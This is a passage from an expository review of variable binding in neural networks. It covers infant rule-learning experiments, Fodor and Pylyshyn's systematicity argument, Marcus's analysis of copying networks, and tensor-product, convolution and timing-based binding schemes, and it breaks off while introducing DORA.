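# Variable binding in neural networks: Relation Networks, their successors, and whether symbol-like abstraction can be learned

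## What variable binding is and how it is tested

Variable binding is the linking of a placeholder to whatever item currently fills it. Algebra relies on it, and so does every computer program. Whether human thought relies on it, and whether artificial neural networks can learn it, has been in dispute for decades. Three groups of made-up syllables are enough to show what it involves: *ga ni ga, li na li, wo fe ?*

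The natural completion is *wo*. Neither of the first two groups contains *wo*, so no stored fact about that syllable can supply the answer. The rule that carries over is that the third syllable repeats the first, whatever the first is. (The syllables come from a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants detected patterns of this kind.) A neural network is a program built from many simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such a network could learn the rule, or it could learn many separate facts about *ga*, *li* and the other syllables in its examples. Those facts would fit the examples equally well but give no answer for *wo*.

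### Variables, values and the link between them

To answer by rule, a solver has to represent the *variables*, A for the first item in a group and B for the second, and their current *values*, *wo* and *fe*. It also has to link each variable to its value, so that *wo* belongs to A and not to B. This temporary link is the *binding*, and it has to change fast, since A held *li* one group earlier and *ga* before that. Finally, the solver needs a rule that contains only variables, here "the third item is A", because a rule that named a particular syllable would not work for the others.

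Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, quote a definition of binding from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and colleagues as "the transitory or permanent tying together of two bits of information", namely a variable and an arbitrary instantiation of it. The key word is "arbitrary", and *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) spells out what it requires. It must be possible to define an operation on a variable without knowing the variable's value, the operation must make the same structural change whatever the value is, and the output must allow an observer to recover the relation between variable and value. Correct answers on many different values are evidence for the first two conditions but much weaker evidence for the third, which is one reason to look inside trained networks as well as at their scores.

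Psychologists and linguists often call variables *roles* and their values *fillers*, especially when the variable is a position in a structure. Van der Velde and de Kamps (2015) discuss the example "John gives Mary a book" in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*. The roles are giver, recipient and given object, and the fillers are John, Mary and the book. People easily understand fillers that are new to a role. Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, give the example "I want to desk you", in which a reader immediately takes "desk" as the verb.

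Kriete and colleagues propose *indirection* as the mechanism for this. One representation serves as a pointer for fetching another, so a process can work on the pointer alone. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant matches ticket 14 to hook 14 and hands over what hangs there, using the same procedure even for a coat the attendant has never seen. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) defines variable binding as indirection plus a separation of codes, in which one of the two linked representations stands for the variable and the other for its value.

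Patterns such as ABA can also be described without placeholders. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a *relation* using a function r(x, y) that takes a pair of items and returns how they relate to each other. Suppose r returns "same" or "different" and is applied to items 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. ABA gives different, same, different. ABB gives different, different, same, and AAA gives "same" three times. *Ga ni ga* and *wo fe wo* give identical lists. A network that computes such lists can complete the pattern by picking the syllable that makes them match, and it is not obvious that it has bound anything to A in doing so.

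### Binding features is a different problem

"Binding" also has a meaning in the study of perception that is easily confused with variable binding. Feature binding is whatever keeps features such as red and apple together as parts of one object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the need for it with a network that has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four units, but so does a green apple beside a red pear, so the activity doesn't show which colour belongs to which fruit.

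Red and square are both contents, and neither is a placeholder. The variable A, by contrast, has no content of its own, and it must accept any item at all, including new ones, while the rule stays fixed. A network could match colours to shapes perfectly in every scene and still have no means of completing *wo fe ?*

Feldman (2012), in the abstract of a review, counts at least four distinct problems under the name of the neural binding problem, including feature binding and variable binding, and says that confusion between them has partly obscured progress on each. Van der Velde and de Kamps accept the separation but reject Feldman's account of how the brain binds variables. The confusion is understandable because both problems involve the same ambiguity. If "John", "Mary" and "loves" are all active together, nothing marks who loves whom, just as in the fruit example. *Dynamically Partitionable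 Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* treats "blue circle" and "the blue circle is above the red square" as two cases of one problem. Greff and colleagues list perceptual and cognitive binding separately but look for a single mechanism to serve both.

Recent usage blurs the line further. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, define variable binding as associating attributes with their entities. Their example is the colours of three squares, which a vision scientist would call feature binding. But the two uses share more than a name, because the models they study pick out a square by its place in the order, whatever its colour, and "third object" is a role in the full sense. To interpret a report of variable binding, readers therefore need to know what the study linked to what, and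 whether the filler could have been an item new to the model.

### Some network arithmetic

A network represents each item as a list of numbers, or vector, called an *embedding*. For example, the embedding of *ga* might be (1, 0) and that of *ni* (0, 1). The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns a raw item into an embedding. A toy encoder could take a three-pixel image with brightnesses (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and output the average of the outer two followed by the middle one, giving (0.7, 0.1). The encoder in Webb and colleagues' 2020 experiments turns a 32-by-32-pixel image, or 1,024 numbers, into an embedding of 128 numbers, and training sets its weights.

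The *inner product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 1) and (3, 4) give 6 + 4 = 10. It often serves as a similarity score. *Ga* with itself scores 1, and *ga* with *ni* scores 0. But the score also grows with the length of the vectors, so (1, 0) scores 3 with (3, 0) and only 1 with itself. The inner product is therefore a reliable test of sameness only when all the embeddings have equal length.

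A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a network of fully connected layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in a common design, replaces a negative result with zero. Two such units can check whether two numbers are equal. One has the weights 1 and −1, the other has −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. The inputs 3 and 3 produce 0, and the inputs 3 and 5 produce 2. These weights work for every pair of numbers, but a network trained on only a few numbers could learn other weights that give the right answers on those numbers and wrong ones elsewhere.

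*Attention* is the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Each stored item has a *key* vector and a *value* vector, and the position that needs information has a *query* vector. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Suppose *wo* has key (1, 0) and value (4, 1), *fe* has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3), and the empty third place has query (2, 0). The scores are then 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about (3.5, 1.2), which is close to the value for *wo*.

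If the keys encode position, that query requests whatever came first. *Attention as Binding* (2025) therefore interprets keys as roles and attention values as fillers, but grants that the match is approximate and is best when the keys barely overlap and the weights fall on few items. "Value" has two meanings here, since a value in attention is a vector to retrieve, whereas the value of a variable is the item that fills it. Papers also differ in how they use "key" and "value". In the 2020 paper by Webb and colleagues, the key is the abstract code and the value is the image embedding, while the 2023 review by Webb and colleagues swaps the two labels.

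### Four tasks

Webb, Sinha and Cohen gave their networks four small tasks that all used the same 100 images, each showing a single Unicode character. Typographic signs can represent the images in text.

In *same/different* discrimination, the solver sees two images and judges whether they match. The pair & & is "same" and & % is "different". A solver that guesses is right half the time.

*Relational match-to-sample* requires the solver to compare two relations. If the source pair is & & and the two target pairs are % @ and § §, the correct choice is § §, because its members match each other as those of the source pair do, although the two pairs have no image in common. The task uses pairs to remove a shortcut present in earlier studies that credited animals with this ability. Those studies used large arrays of objects, so a solver could succeed by judging how varied each array looked.

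*Distribution-of-three* comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. The reduced version has two rows, which must contain the same three images in some order. If the first row is & % @ and the second is @ & ?, with the options %, §, @ and &, the answer is %.

*Identity rules* is the syllable puzzle with images instead of syllables. For example, the first row is & % &, the second is @ § ?, and the solver chooses from @, §, % and ¶. The solver must work out whether the first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, then apply the same pattern to the second row. Here the pattern is ABA, so the answer is @. A stands for & in the first row and @ in the second, so a solver that uses variables must rebind A between rows. Guessing is right 25 per cent of the time on this task and on distribution-of-three.

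### Which items the network has met before

A score on any of these tasks is hard to interpret without knowing which images appeared in training. A network could learn separately, for each of the 100 images, that the image next to itself counts as "same". It could then handle every pairing of those 100 images but could not handle a 101st. To distinguish such a network from one with a general rule, Webb and colleagues use a *withheld-item test*. They train the network on problems made from 100 − m of the images, then test it on the same rule with problems made only from the m withheld images.

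They set m to 0, 50, 85 and 95, and also to 98 for same/different. At m = 98, training uses only two images, which make four problems: & &, % %, & % and % &. The test problems all use the other 98 images. At m = 0, the test only puts familiar images into new orders, so the network with 100 separate facts could pass it.

Many tests of generalization are of this milder kind. Kriete and colleagues use three-word sentences in which any of ten words can be the agent, the verb or the patient (the one acted upon), which makes 1,000 possible sentences. They train their networks on 200 of these. The standard test uses 100 new sentences, but every word has already appeared in every role during training. In the hardest test, two words appear as patients that were never patients during training. This is a real extension because the pairing of role and filler is new, but both words appeared in other roles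 during training.

Van der Velde and de Kamps make the same distinction for language. They cite an estimate of 10<sup>20</sup> possible English sentences of up to 20 words, so almost any sentence is a new arrangement of known words. In Feldman's example, one of the words may be new too. A listener who is told about a granddaughter called Sonnet, who is brilliant, can answer the question "who is brilliant?" even if they have never heard the name before.

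Passing the withheld-item test does not show that the rule would work on photographs, because the withheld images are Unicode characters in the same format as the training images. Raising m leaves fewer training images and can also reduce the number of training problems. Every task except same/different has 10,000 training problems up to m = 85. At m = 95, only five training images remain, and relational match-to-sample drops to 480 problems and distribution-of-three to 360. A failure on either task could therefore come from having too few images or too few problems. Identity rules still has 8,640 problems at m = 95, though some are duplicates, so a failure on that task is easier to attribute to the lack of images.

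### Five views

Researchers disagree about what a network needs to pass such tests. Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the design itself must contain variables and operations over them. A second camp holds that neural machinery can bind variables using vector operations, the timing of activity, or pointers. Supporters of the Relation Network expect one learned function, applied to every pair of items with the results summed, to be enough. Supporters of the relational bottleneck argue that later processing should receive only the relations between items, not their features, because a network with access to the features may use them to fit its training examples. Others hold that ordinary networks learn variables unaided when their training data vary enough. They can point to *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), which reports that a trained Transformer's internal states for a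 given variable cluster together regardless of the surrounding code, at least along dimensions the researchers selected for predicting the variable.

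## The view that variables must be built in

The case for building variables into a network begins with an argument about human thought in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network, and defended what they called the Classical view, that the mind manipulates structured symbols much as a computer does. Their main complaint was that networks leave a basic fact about thought unexplained, and they were less concerned with failures at particular tasks.

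### Systematicity

The argument has five steps.

1. The ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain this pattern, called *systematicity*, and not merely allow for it.
3. The only explanation on offer is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.
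4. The content-bearing units of a connectionist network do not contain one another as parts. The only basic relation between them is that activity in one causes activity in another.
5. So the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

To support the opening step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals, though they call this an empirical bet. They expect that no animal can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the picture with the triangle larger than the square.

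A small example illustrates the claim about networks. Suppose one unit stands for "A and B" and excites another unit that stands for A, so the network can infer A from "A and B". The first unit's label contains the letter A, but the unit itself does not contain the second unit, and changing the labels would not change how the network runs. A Classical machine writes down the expression "A & B", which has "A" as a physical part, and a single operation turns any expression of the form "P & Q" into "P". The network needs a separate unit and connections for each new conjunction, and nothing guarantees that they exist.

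Roles and fillers raise the same difficulty. A network could have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the loved one. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these two units are no more closely related than any other pair, so a network with one of them might well lack the other. In variable-binding terms, such a network stores each pairing of role and filler as a single item and has no separate representation of John that it could use in different roles.

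A connectionist might answer that every network can be built with both units. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this leaves unexplained why only networks of that sort occur in nature, and that the only mechanism known to ensure this is a Classical one. They agree that simple units can be wired together into a Classical machine. In that case, they say, the network describes only the hardware that *implements* a symbol system, and thinking is explained by the symbols.

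This last move makes the argument hard to lose, because a defender can describe any systematic network as an implementation. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) therefore states the challenge as explaining systematicity without merely implementing a Classical architecture, and notes that it was generally unclear whether the models put forward since 1988 had met it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to the claim about networks instead. Connectionists had made numerous attempts to give their networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. (Binding with vectors is one such attempt.)

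In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) defines "implement" in a testable way. A network implements a symbolic procedure if the two make the same predictions and their intermediate states correspond.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus also shifted the dispute from what networks can represent to what they can learn. The rules at issue apply to every item in some class and give each item its own output. The simplest is copying, f(x) = x, and another is adding *-ed* to a verb. Memorised answers don't help with a new input, because its correct output is also new.

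In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) describes training examples that pair 1010 with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000. When Marcus asked people what goes with 1111, they said 1111. But the training examples are all even binary numbers, which end in 0, and a standard network trained on such numbers generally outputs 1110.

A network with no layers between input and output is enough to show why. It has four inputs and four outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all four inputs, and all sixteen weights start at 0.1. It trains on the eight even four-bit numbers, from 0000 to 1110. After each example, every weight changes by this rule:

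weight change = learning rate × error × input

The error is the target minus the actual output, and the input is the activity of the unit the connection comes from. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the first example is 1010. Output 1 is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and its target is 1, so its error is 0.8. Its weight from input 1 rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and its weight from input 4 changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0. Output 4 is also 0.2, but its target is 0, so its error is −0.2. Its weights from inputs 1 and 3 both fall by 0.1, to 0, and its weight from input 4 does not change.

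After enough passes through the eight examples, inputs 1, 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1 to their own output and 0 to the others. The weights from input 4 are all still 0.1, because input 4 was 0 in every example and so every change to them was 0. Given 1111, the network produces 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, which round to 1110. Copying the last digit would have required a weight of 1 from input 4 to output 4.

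Marcus calls this *input independence*. The equation in the 1998 paper has an additional factor for units with an S-shaped response, but it still multiplies by the input. The counterpart for outputs is *output independence*. The weights into output 4 change only in response to output 4's own errors, so they are unaffected by the other three outputs having learned to copy their inputs. Extra layers do not remove the problem, because each output still has to learn separately how to use what the layer below supplies.

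The simulations matched the equations' predictions. Marcus trained a network with ten inputs, ten intermediate units and ten outputs to copy binary numbers. The network learned the task when trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, but when it was trained only on the even numbers, its output for 1111111111 ended in 0, whatever the learning rate, the number of layers or the order of the examples.

Giving the network experience of the missing digit in another task did not help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits using even numbers only. It did not extend reversal to the odd numbers. A network that predicts the next word behaved similarly. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even after it had received the word in "the bee sniffs the blicket".

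1110 is not an irrational answer, because the last digit was never 1 in the training examples and the network extends that frequency to the new case. Marcus grants this. He objects that people answer differently, so a model of people must do so too.

### What the result assumes

The result depends on how one describes the inputs. Marcus distinguishes the training set, which is the examples themselves, from the *training space*, which contains every input whose feature values all occurred in training. With the four training numbers above, 0110 is new but lies inside the training space, while 1111 lies outside it because no training number ended in 1. The proof applies only to inputs outside the training space. Marcus allows that these networks sometimes generalize well inside it.

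A withheld-item test can therefore be easier than it looks. In the tasks of Webb and colleagues, if the features are pixels, a withheld character lies outside the training space only if it has a pixel value that no training character had in the same position. This becomes more likely as more characters are withheld from training, so success with 50 withheld bears less directly on Marcus's argument than success with 95 or 98.

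The result also depends on using several units per variable, with each unit standing for one feature. A network could instead use a single input unit whose level of activity represents the whole number, so that 1111 is an activity of 15, with one connection to a single output unit. A few examples are enough to set the connection's weight to 1, and the network then copies 15 as readily as 14. Marcus accepts this but denies that it is an alternative to symbols, since the unit is a variable, its activity is the value, and the weight of 1 is a copy instruction. Such a network is also very limited and could not, for instance, learn which telephone number goes with which name.

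The proof also assumes that the network learns each weight separately. One critic of a draft of the 1998 paper proposed sliding a network with one input and one output along the string, so that the same weight handles every digit. This works, but Marcus replies that it amounts to a short symbolic program that copies each digit until none remain. Either way, the proof does not cover networks with shared weights. A Transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, and a Relation Network applies one function to every pair of items, so neither has to relearn the same thing for each position or pair. Both may still have trouble with an item whose features are new.

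Many critics suggested describing each word by a set of features, such as its sounds, so that no word would be wholly new. Marcus replies that some new words will still have untrained features. He also argues that a network that must keep several candidates active at once will confuse them. If *a* is 1010, *b* is 1100, *c* is 0011 and *d* is 0101, then activating *a* and *d* together gives 1111, and so does activating *b* and *c*. This second reply applies to networks that must represent several answers on the same units, but not to those that need to name only one item, as in the identity-rules task.

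### What Marcus would build in

According to *Relations between Variables*, a system must instead distinguish variables from their values, represent relations between variables, bind a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and work out from examples which relation holds. Marcus suggests that the brain binds values to variables using *registers*, which hold a value until something overwrites it. A single unit that feeds its output back into itself can serve as a simple register. With suitable weights, an input near 1 switches it on, an input near 0 switches it off, and an intermediate input leaves it unchanged.

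Registers would account for how fast bindings change. A driver who has parked in lot L for years but chose lot E today can find the car in the evening, even though a single experience has to override the habit. Because registers only store values, Marcus adds a set of basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", each defined in advance for every possible content of the registers. Learning a new rule would then mean choosing a combination of these instructions. Marcus leaves open how the brain makes that choice.

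Marcus applies the proposal to only part of the mind. He thinks that networks without variables may be adequate for motor control, where people often fail to generalize far from what they practised. For the English past tense, Marcus and colleagues favour both a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones such as *sing* (*sang*).

### The experiment with infants

If variables are built into the mind, very young children should show signs of them. Marcus and three colleagues tested this in 1999 with seven-month-old infants, in an experiment that *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes in full. One group of infants heard ABA patterns such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and another heard ABB patterns such as *ga ti ti*. Each group heard sixteen different triplets three times each in random order, which took about two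 minutes. All the infants then heard the same four test triplets, *wo fe wo*, *de ko de*, *wo fe fe* and *de ko ko*, made from syllables that had not appeared in the first phase.

The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards the loudspeaker playing each triplet. Infants looked longer when a triplet broke the pattern they had heard before, and the difference was statistically significant. They could not have relied on which familiar syllables tend to follow one another, because all the syllables in the test were new.

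The infants could, however, have learned a pattern of voicing instead of a pattern of syllables, since some consonants are voiced, like *g*, and others are unvoiced, like *t*. A second experiment ruled this out by using only voiced consonants in the first phase and mixing the two kinds in the test, as in *ba po ba*. The result was the same. For a network that codes syllables by their phonetic features, voicing in this experiment is like the last digit in the copying task, because it never varies in training. A third experiment compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not succeed merely by noticing one, but they still told the patterns apart.

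Looking longer at one pattern than at another is weaker evidence than completing a pattern. Alhama and Zuidema conclude that the infants had at least picked up some regularity that distinguished the two patterns. They also find the rule-based explanation incomplete, because it describes the rule that infants end up with but not how they arrive at it. A multi-laboratory study, *ManyBabies 3*, has since revisited rule learning in infants. Marcus's case against the networks does not depend on the infant result, though, since adults easily copy 1111 and complete "a blicket is a".

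### The models offered in reply

Marcus and colleagues reported that a *simple recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a trace of what came before, could not predict the third syllable of the test triplets. Within a year, other researchers had published at least nine models of the infant results. Marcus responded to most of them by looking for where a variable had been introduced into the model.

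Shultz's network has three inputs, one for each position in the triplet, and codes each syllable as a number, with *ga* as 1, *li* as 3 and *ni* as 7. Its task is to reproduce its input, and it does so more accurately for triplets that fit the training pattern. Marcus sees this as another single-unit case, with each input acting as a variable. He makes the same objection to Negishi's recurrent network, which codes vowel height and place of articulation as continuous quantities. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced that the objection applies to Negishi's network, because its intermediate units respond non-linearly and also receive input from the network's memory, so nothing in it simply copies a value from input to output.

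Seidenberg and Elman's model trains an ordinary network with a signal from an outside teacher, which outputs 1 when two syllables match and 0 when they differ. Marcus concludes that the teacher contains the rule. Gasser and Colunga's model has units that measure how similar two syllables are. Marcus does not dispute that this would work, but notes that the designers fixed the comparison in advance for all possible syllables. Their model resembles later designs that compare pairs.

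Two other models have no such component, and Marcus argues that they fit the evidence poorly. Christiansen and Curtin's network predicted the boundaries between words better in triplets that broke the pattern, which might explain why infants looked longer at them. But the gaps between words lasted 250 milliseconds in both training and test, so infants had no reason to notice them only in the test, and Christiansen and Curtin gave no statistical test of their main result. Altmann and Dienes added a layer to a recurrent network and froze some of its weights during the test. After training on ABA, their network learned *wo fe wo* faster than *wo fe fe*. But Marcus and Bandi Rao found that once the network had learned *wo fe wo*, it favoured *fe wo wo* over *fe wo fe*, apparently because it had learned to predict *wo* at the end. Infants treated *fe wo wo* as the one that broke the pattern.

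Dominey and Ramus supplied the most direct evidence for Marcus by comparing two versions of one model. The model reproduced the infant results only when it included a short-term store and a component that compares the store's contents with the current syllable.

Marcus concludes that the models with operations over variables capture the results and the others fail. He is more cautious in the chapter's table. Of the five models he lists as having such operations, only Dominey and Ramus's gets a plain "yes" for generalizing freely to new items, and the other four get "probably yes". Marcus also decided after the fact which models contained variables. Alhama and Zuidema, reviewing the same literature two decades later, call the debate unsettled. They add that the modellers used such different criteria of success that their results are hard to compare, and that some of them did not clearly succeed.

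### The argument and modern networks

The networks in these exchanges were tiny, but Marcus later made a similar complaint about deep learning. Marcus (2020) describes deep learning systems as brittle, dependent on large amounts of data and unable to cope with situations that differ even slightly from their training. In 1998, Marcus had derived a specific failure from the equations of a specific kind of network. The 2020 claim is broader and generalizes from the observed behaviour of many systems, so better systems can overturn it.

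Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that large language models do not show the piecemeal abilities Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks. For example, a model that handles "dogs chase cats" also handles "cats chase dogs". The evidence for this is partly anecdotal. The researchers concede that new architectures alone do not solve the problem and that training on perfectly systematic data does not by itself produce systematic generalization. They give much of the credit to scale and to training across many related tasks.

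If that is right, it weakens the third step of the 1988 argument, since training would be a source of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider. They could still reply that training had produced an implementation of a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues do not rule this out. They expect networks to fall somewhere between simply implementing symbol systems and making symbols unnecessary. They think settling the question will take a better understanding of the models' internal workings and a clearer account of when one system implements another.

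## The view that binding can be done with vectors, timing or pointers

Marcus suggested that the brain uses registers to bind values to variables. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, observed that most networks of the time already had registers of a sort. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, each through its own pool of units. Each pool acted as a variable whose value was the letter in it, so the network could take in no more than seven letters at a time. Smolensky, who began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, wanted the variables themselves to be patterns of activity that could share units.

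Other designs bind variables through the timing of activity, or through pointers from one group of units to another. All of these designs include an explicit binding operation, but they differ in how much else the designer supplies.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

The *tensor product* of two vectors, written ⊗, is the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Smolensky binds a filler to a role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, and represents a whole structure by adding up the grids:

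s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Take *wo fe wo*, a sequence of the form ABA, and let *wo* be (1, 2) and *fe* be (3, 1). The roles are the three positions. If their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum is a grid with *wo* in the first column, *fe* in the second and *wo* in the third. That is just a set of registers. But the roles can also be (2, 2, 1), (2, −1, −2) and (1, −2, 2). These are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two of them is 0, and the grid becomes:

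| | Role unit 1 | Role unit 2 | Role unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler unit 1 | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| Filler unit 2 | 8 | −1 | 4 |

The 9 at the top left is 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1, so all three syllables contribute to it. To recover the second syllable, the network *unbinds* the second role by taking the inner product of each row with (2, −1, −2). The top row gives 18 + 3 + 6 = 27 and the bottom row gives 16 + 1 − 8 = 9. Dividing both by 9, the inner product of the role with itself, gives (3, 1), which is *fe*.

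The same arithmetic can complete *wo fe ?*. A network unbinds the first role, multiplies the result by the third role and adds the new grid to the old one. None of these steps depends on which syllable came first, which satisfies the requirement that an operation on a variable must not depend on its value. The steps would therefore work equally well for a syllable the network was not trained on.

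But it does so only if the designer fixes the steps in advance. If an ordinary trainable layer has to learn the copying from examples in which filler unit 2 is always 0, the weights from that row of the grid never change, and Marcus's problem with the last binary digit returns. The tensor product also doesn't determine whether the third syllable should copy the first, as in ABA, or the second, as in ABB, so something else has to infer that from the examples.

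### Overlapping roles and growing grids

Unbinding a role with its own vector recovers its filler without mixing in others only when the roles are orthogonal. Let the first role be (1, 0, 0), the second (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the third (0, 0, 1). The first two have an inner product of 0.6, so unbinding the first role gives *wo* plus 0.6 times *fe*, or (2.8, 2.6), instead of (1, 2). Smolensky calls this *intrusion*. The weight of the intruding filler, relative to that of the correct one, is the cosine of the angle between their roles times the length of the intruding role divided by the length of the role being unbound.

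Intrusion can be avoided if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Here the unbinding vector for the first role is (1, −0.75, 0), which recovers (1, 2) exactly. But at most N role vectors of length N can be independent, so a sequence of more than N items must involve some error.

Smolensky also calculated how fast the error grows when the roles are random vectors of length 1. In N dimensions, two such vectors overlap on average by about √(2 / π(N − 1)), which is 0.08 for N = 100. At that size, a structure can hold about 13 bindings before the expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is conservative, because intrusions can be positive or negative and partly cancel. The tensor product representation gets gradually noisier as bindings are added,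 whereas a set of registers runs out of slots. Smolensky calls this gradual decline graceful saturation.

Size is the more serious problem. If fillers and roles are each represented by 100 numbers, a binding needs 10,000. If the resulting structure fills a role in a larger one, as a clause does in a sentence, the total rises to a million.

The choice of roles also matters. Suppose a network must hold the pairs *ab* and *cd* at the same time, with first and second position as the roles. The sum contains *a* and *c* in first position and *b* and *d* in second, which is also the sum for *ad* and *cb*. This is the same ambiguity as in the red apple and green pear example. Smolensky's remedy is to use neighbours as roles, so that *ab* becomes *a* in the role "followed by *b*". These roles also have weaknesses. With one neighbour on each side as context, a string of three *a*'s contains the same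 bindings as a string of four.

### Keeping the size fixed

In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed *holographic reduced representations*, in which a binding is no bigger than its parts. They replace the tensor product with *circular convolution*, which *Quantum Aspects of Semantic Analysis and Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* describes as a "compressed form" of it. For a filler f and a role r of n numbers each, counted from 0, entry k of the binding is

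b<sub>k</sub> = f₀r<sub>k</sub> + f₁r<sub>k−1</sub> + … + f<sub>n−1</sub>r<sub>k−n+1</sub>

where positions below 0 wrap round to the end. The filler (1, 2, 0) and the role (2, 2, 1) have nine products between them, and convolution adds these up in threes to give (4, 6, 5). A clause bound in this way can fill a role in a sentence, and the sentence will still have three numbers.

Compressing nine numbers into three loses information. To unbind, the network convolves the result with a rearranged copy of the role, which yields the filler plus noise. The noise increases with the number of bindings but decreases as the vectors get longer, so practical systems use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Plate's systems then compare the noisy result with a stored list of known items and output the nearest. This works for a new item only if the system adds it to the list when it first appears.

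*Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) lists two further binding operations, one of which multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If every entry is 1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so variable × variable × value = value, as *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* notes. For example, the variable (1, −1, −1, 1) and the value (1, 1, −1, −1) give the binding (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying that by the variable again returns the value. When two or more bindings are added together, multiplying by one variable returns its value plus noise, because each of the other bindings adds a 1 or −1 to every entry.

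In Smolensky's scheme, the modeller chooses the roles and converts the training examples into tensor products before the network receives them. Smolensky warned that "an excessively generous representation may essentially solve the problem in advance." The scheme allows some learning. A simple learning rule can find the unbinding vectors if a teacher supplies them as targets, and another procedure can search for good role vectors. But Smolensky judged the learning methods of 1990 too weak for networks to discover representations of linguistic structure unaided.

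Later systems learn more of the binding scheme. The network in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019) uses trained weights to compute a filler vector and a role vector for each word. The role vector is a weighted mixture of learned roles, so designers don't have to specify roles such as subject and object. The multiplication that binds filler to role is still fixed. Building it in may also be unnecessary, since McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, find that tensor products closely approximate the representations of networks that were not designed to use them.

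### Units that fire together

Timing can bind objects to roles without multiplication. LISA, a model of analogy that John Hummel and Keith Holyoak published in 1997, has units for objects and units for roles. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in phase with the units for the lover, and the units for Mary fire in phase with the units for the loved one. The two pairs fire alternately. "Mary loves John" uses the same units in the opposite pairing, so LISA does not have the separate John-as-lover and John-as-loved units that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

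Taking turns limits how many bindings can be active at once. Suppose each pair needs 25 milliseconds to fire and must fire again within 125 milliseconds or its activity will fade. Then five pairs fit, and a sixth would have to fire at the same time as another, making it unclear which filler belongs to which role. In *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Leon describes a related model in which slower oscillations leave room for more bindings. Supporters count this limit in favour of binding by timing, because human working memory also holds only a few things at once. A tensor product has no comparable limit on how many bindings it can hold, although Smolensky allows that a network might be able to create only a few at a time.

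A firing pattern also disappears when the activity stops. To remember that John loves Mary, a network of this kind needs something more permanent, such as a dedicated unit that links John to the lover role and restarts the pattern when activated.

LISA's designers specified its roles by hand. Its successor was meant to learn them.

### From Breakout to Pong

Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) describe that successor, DORA, in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*. In DORA, the units for a role and its filler fire one directly after the other rather than together, and out of step with the units for other role-filler pairs.

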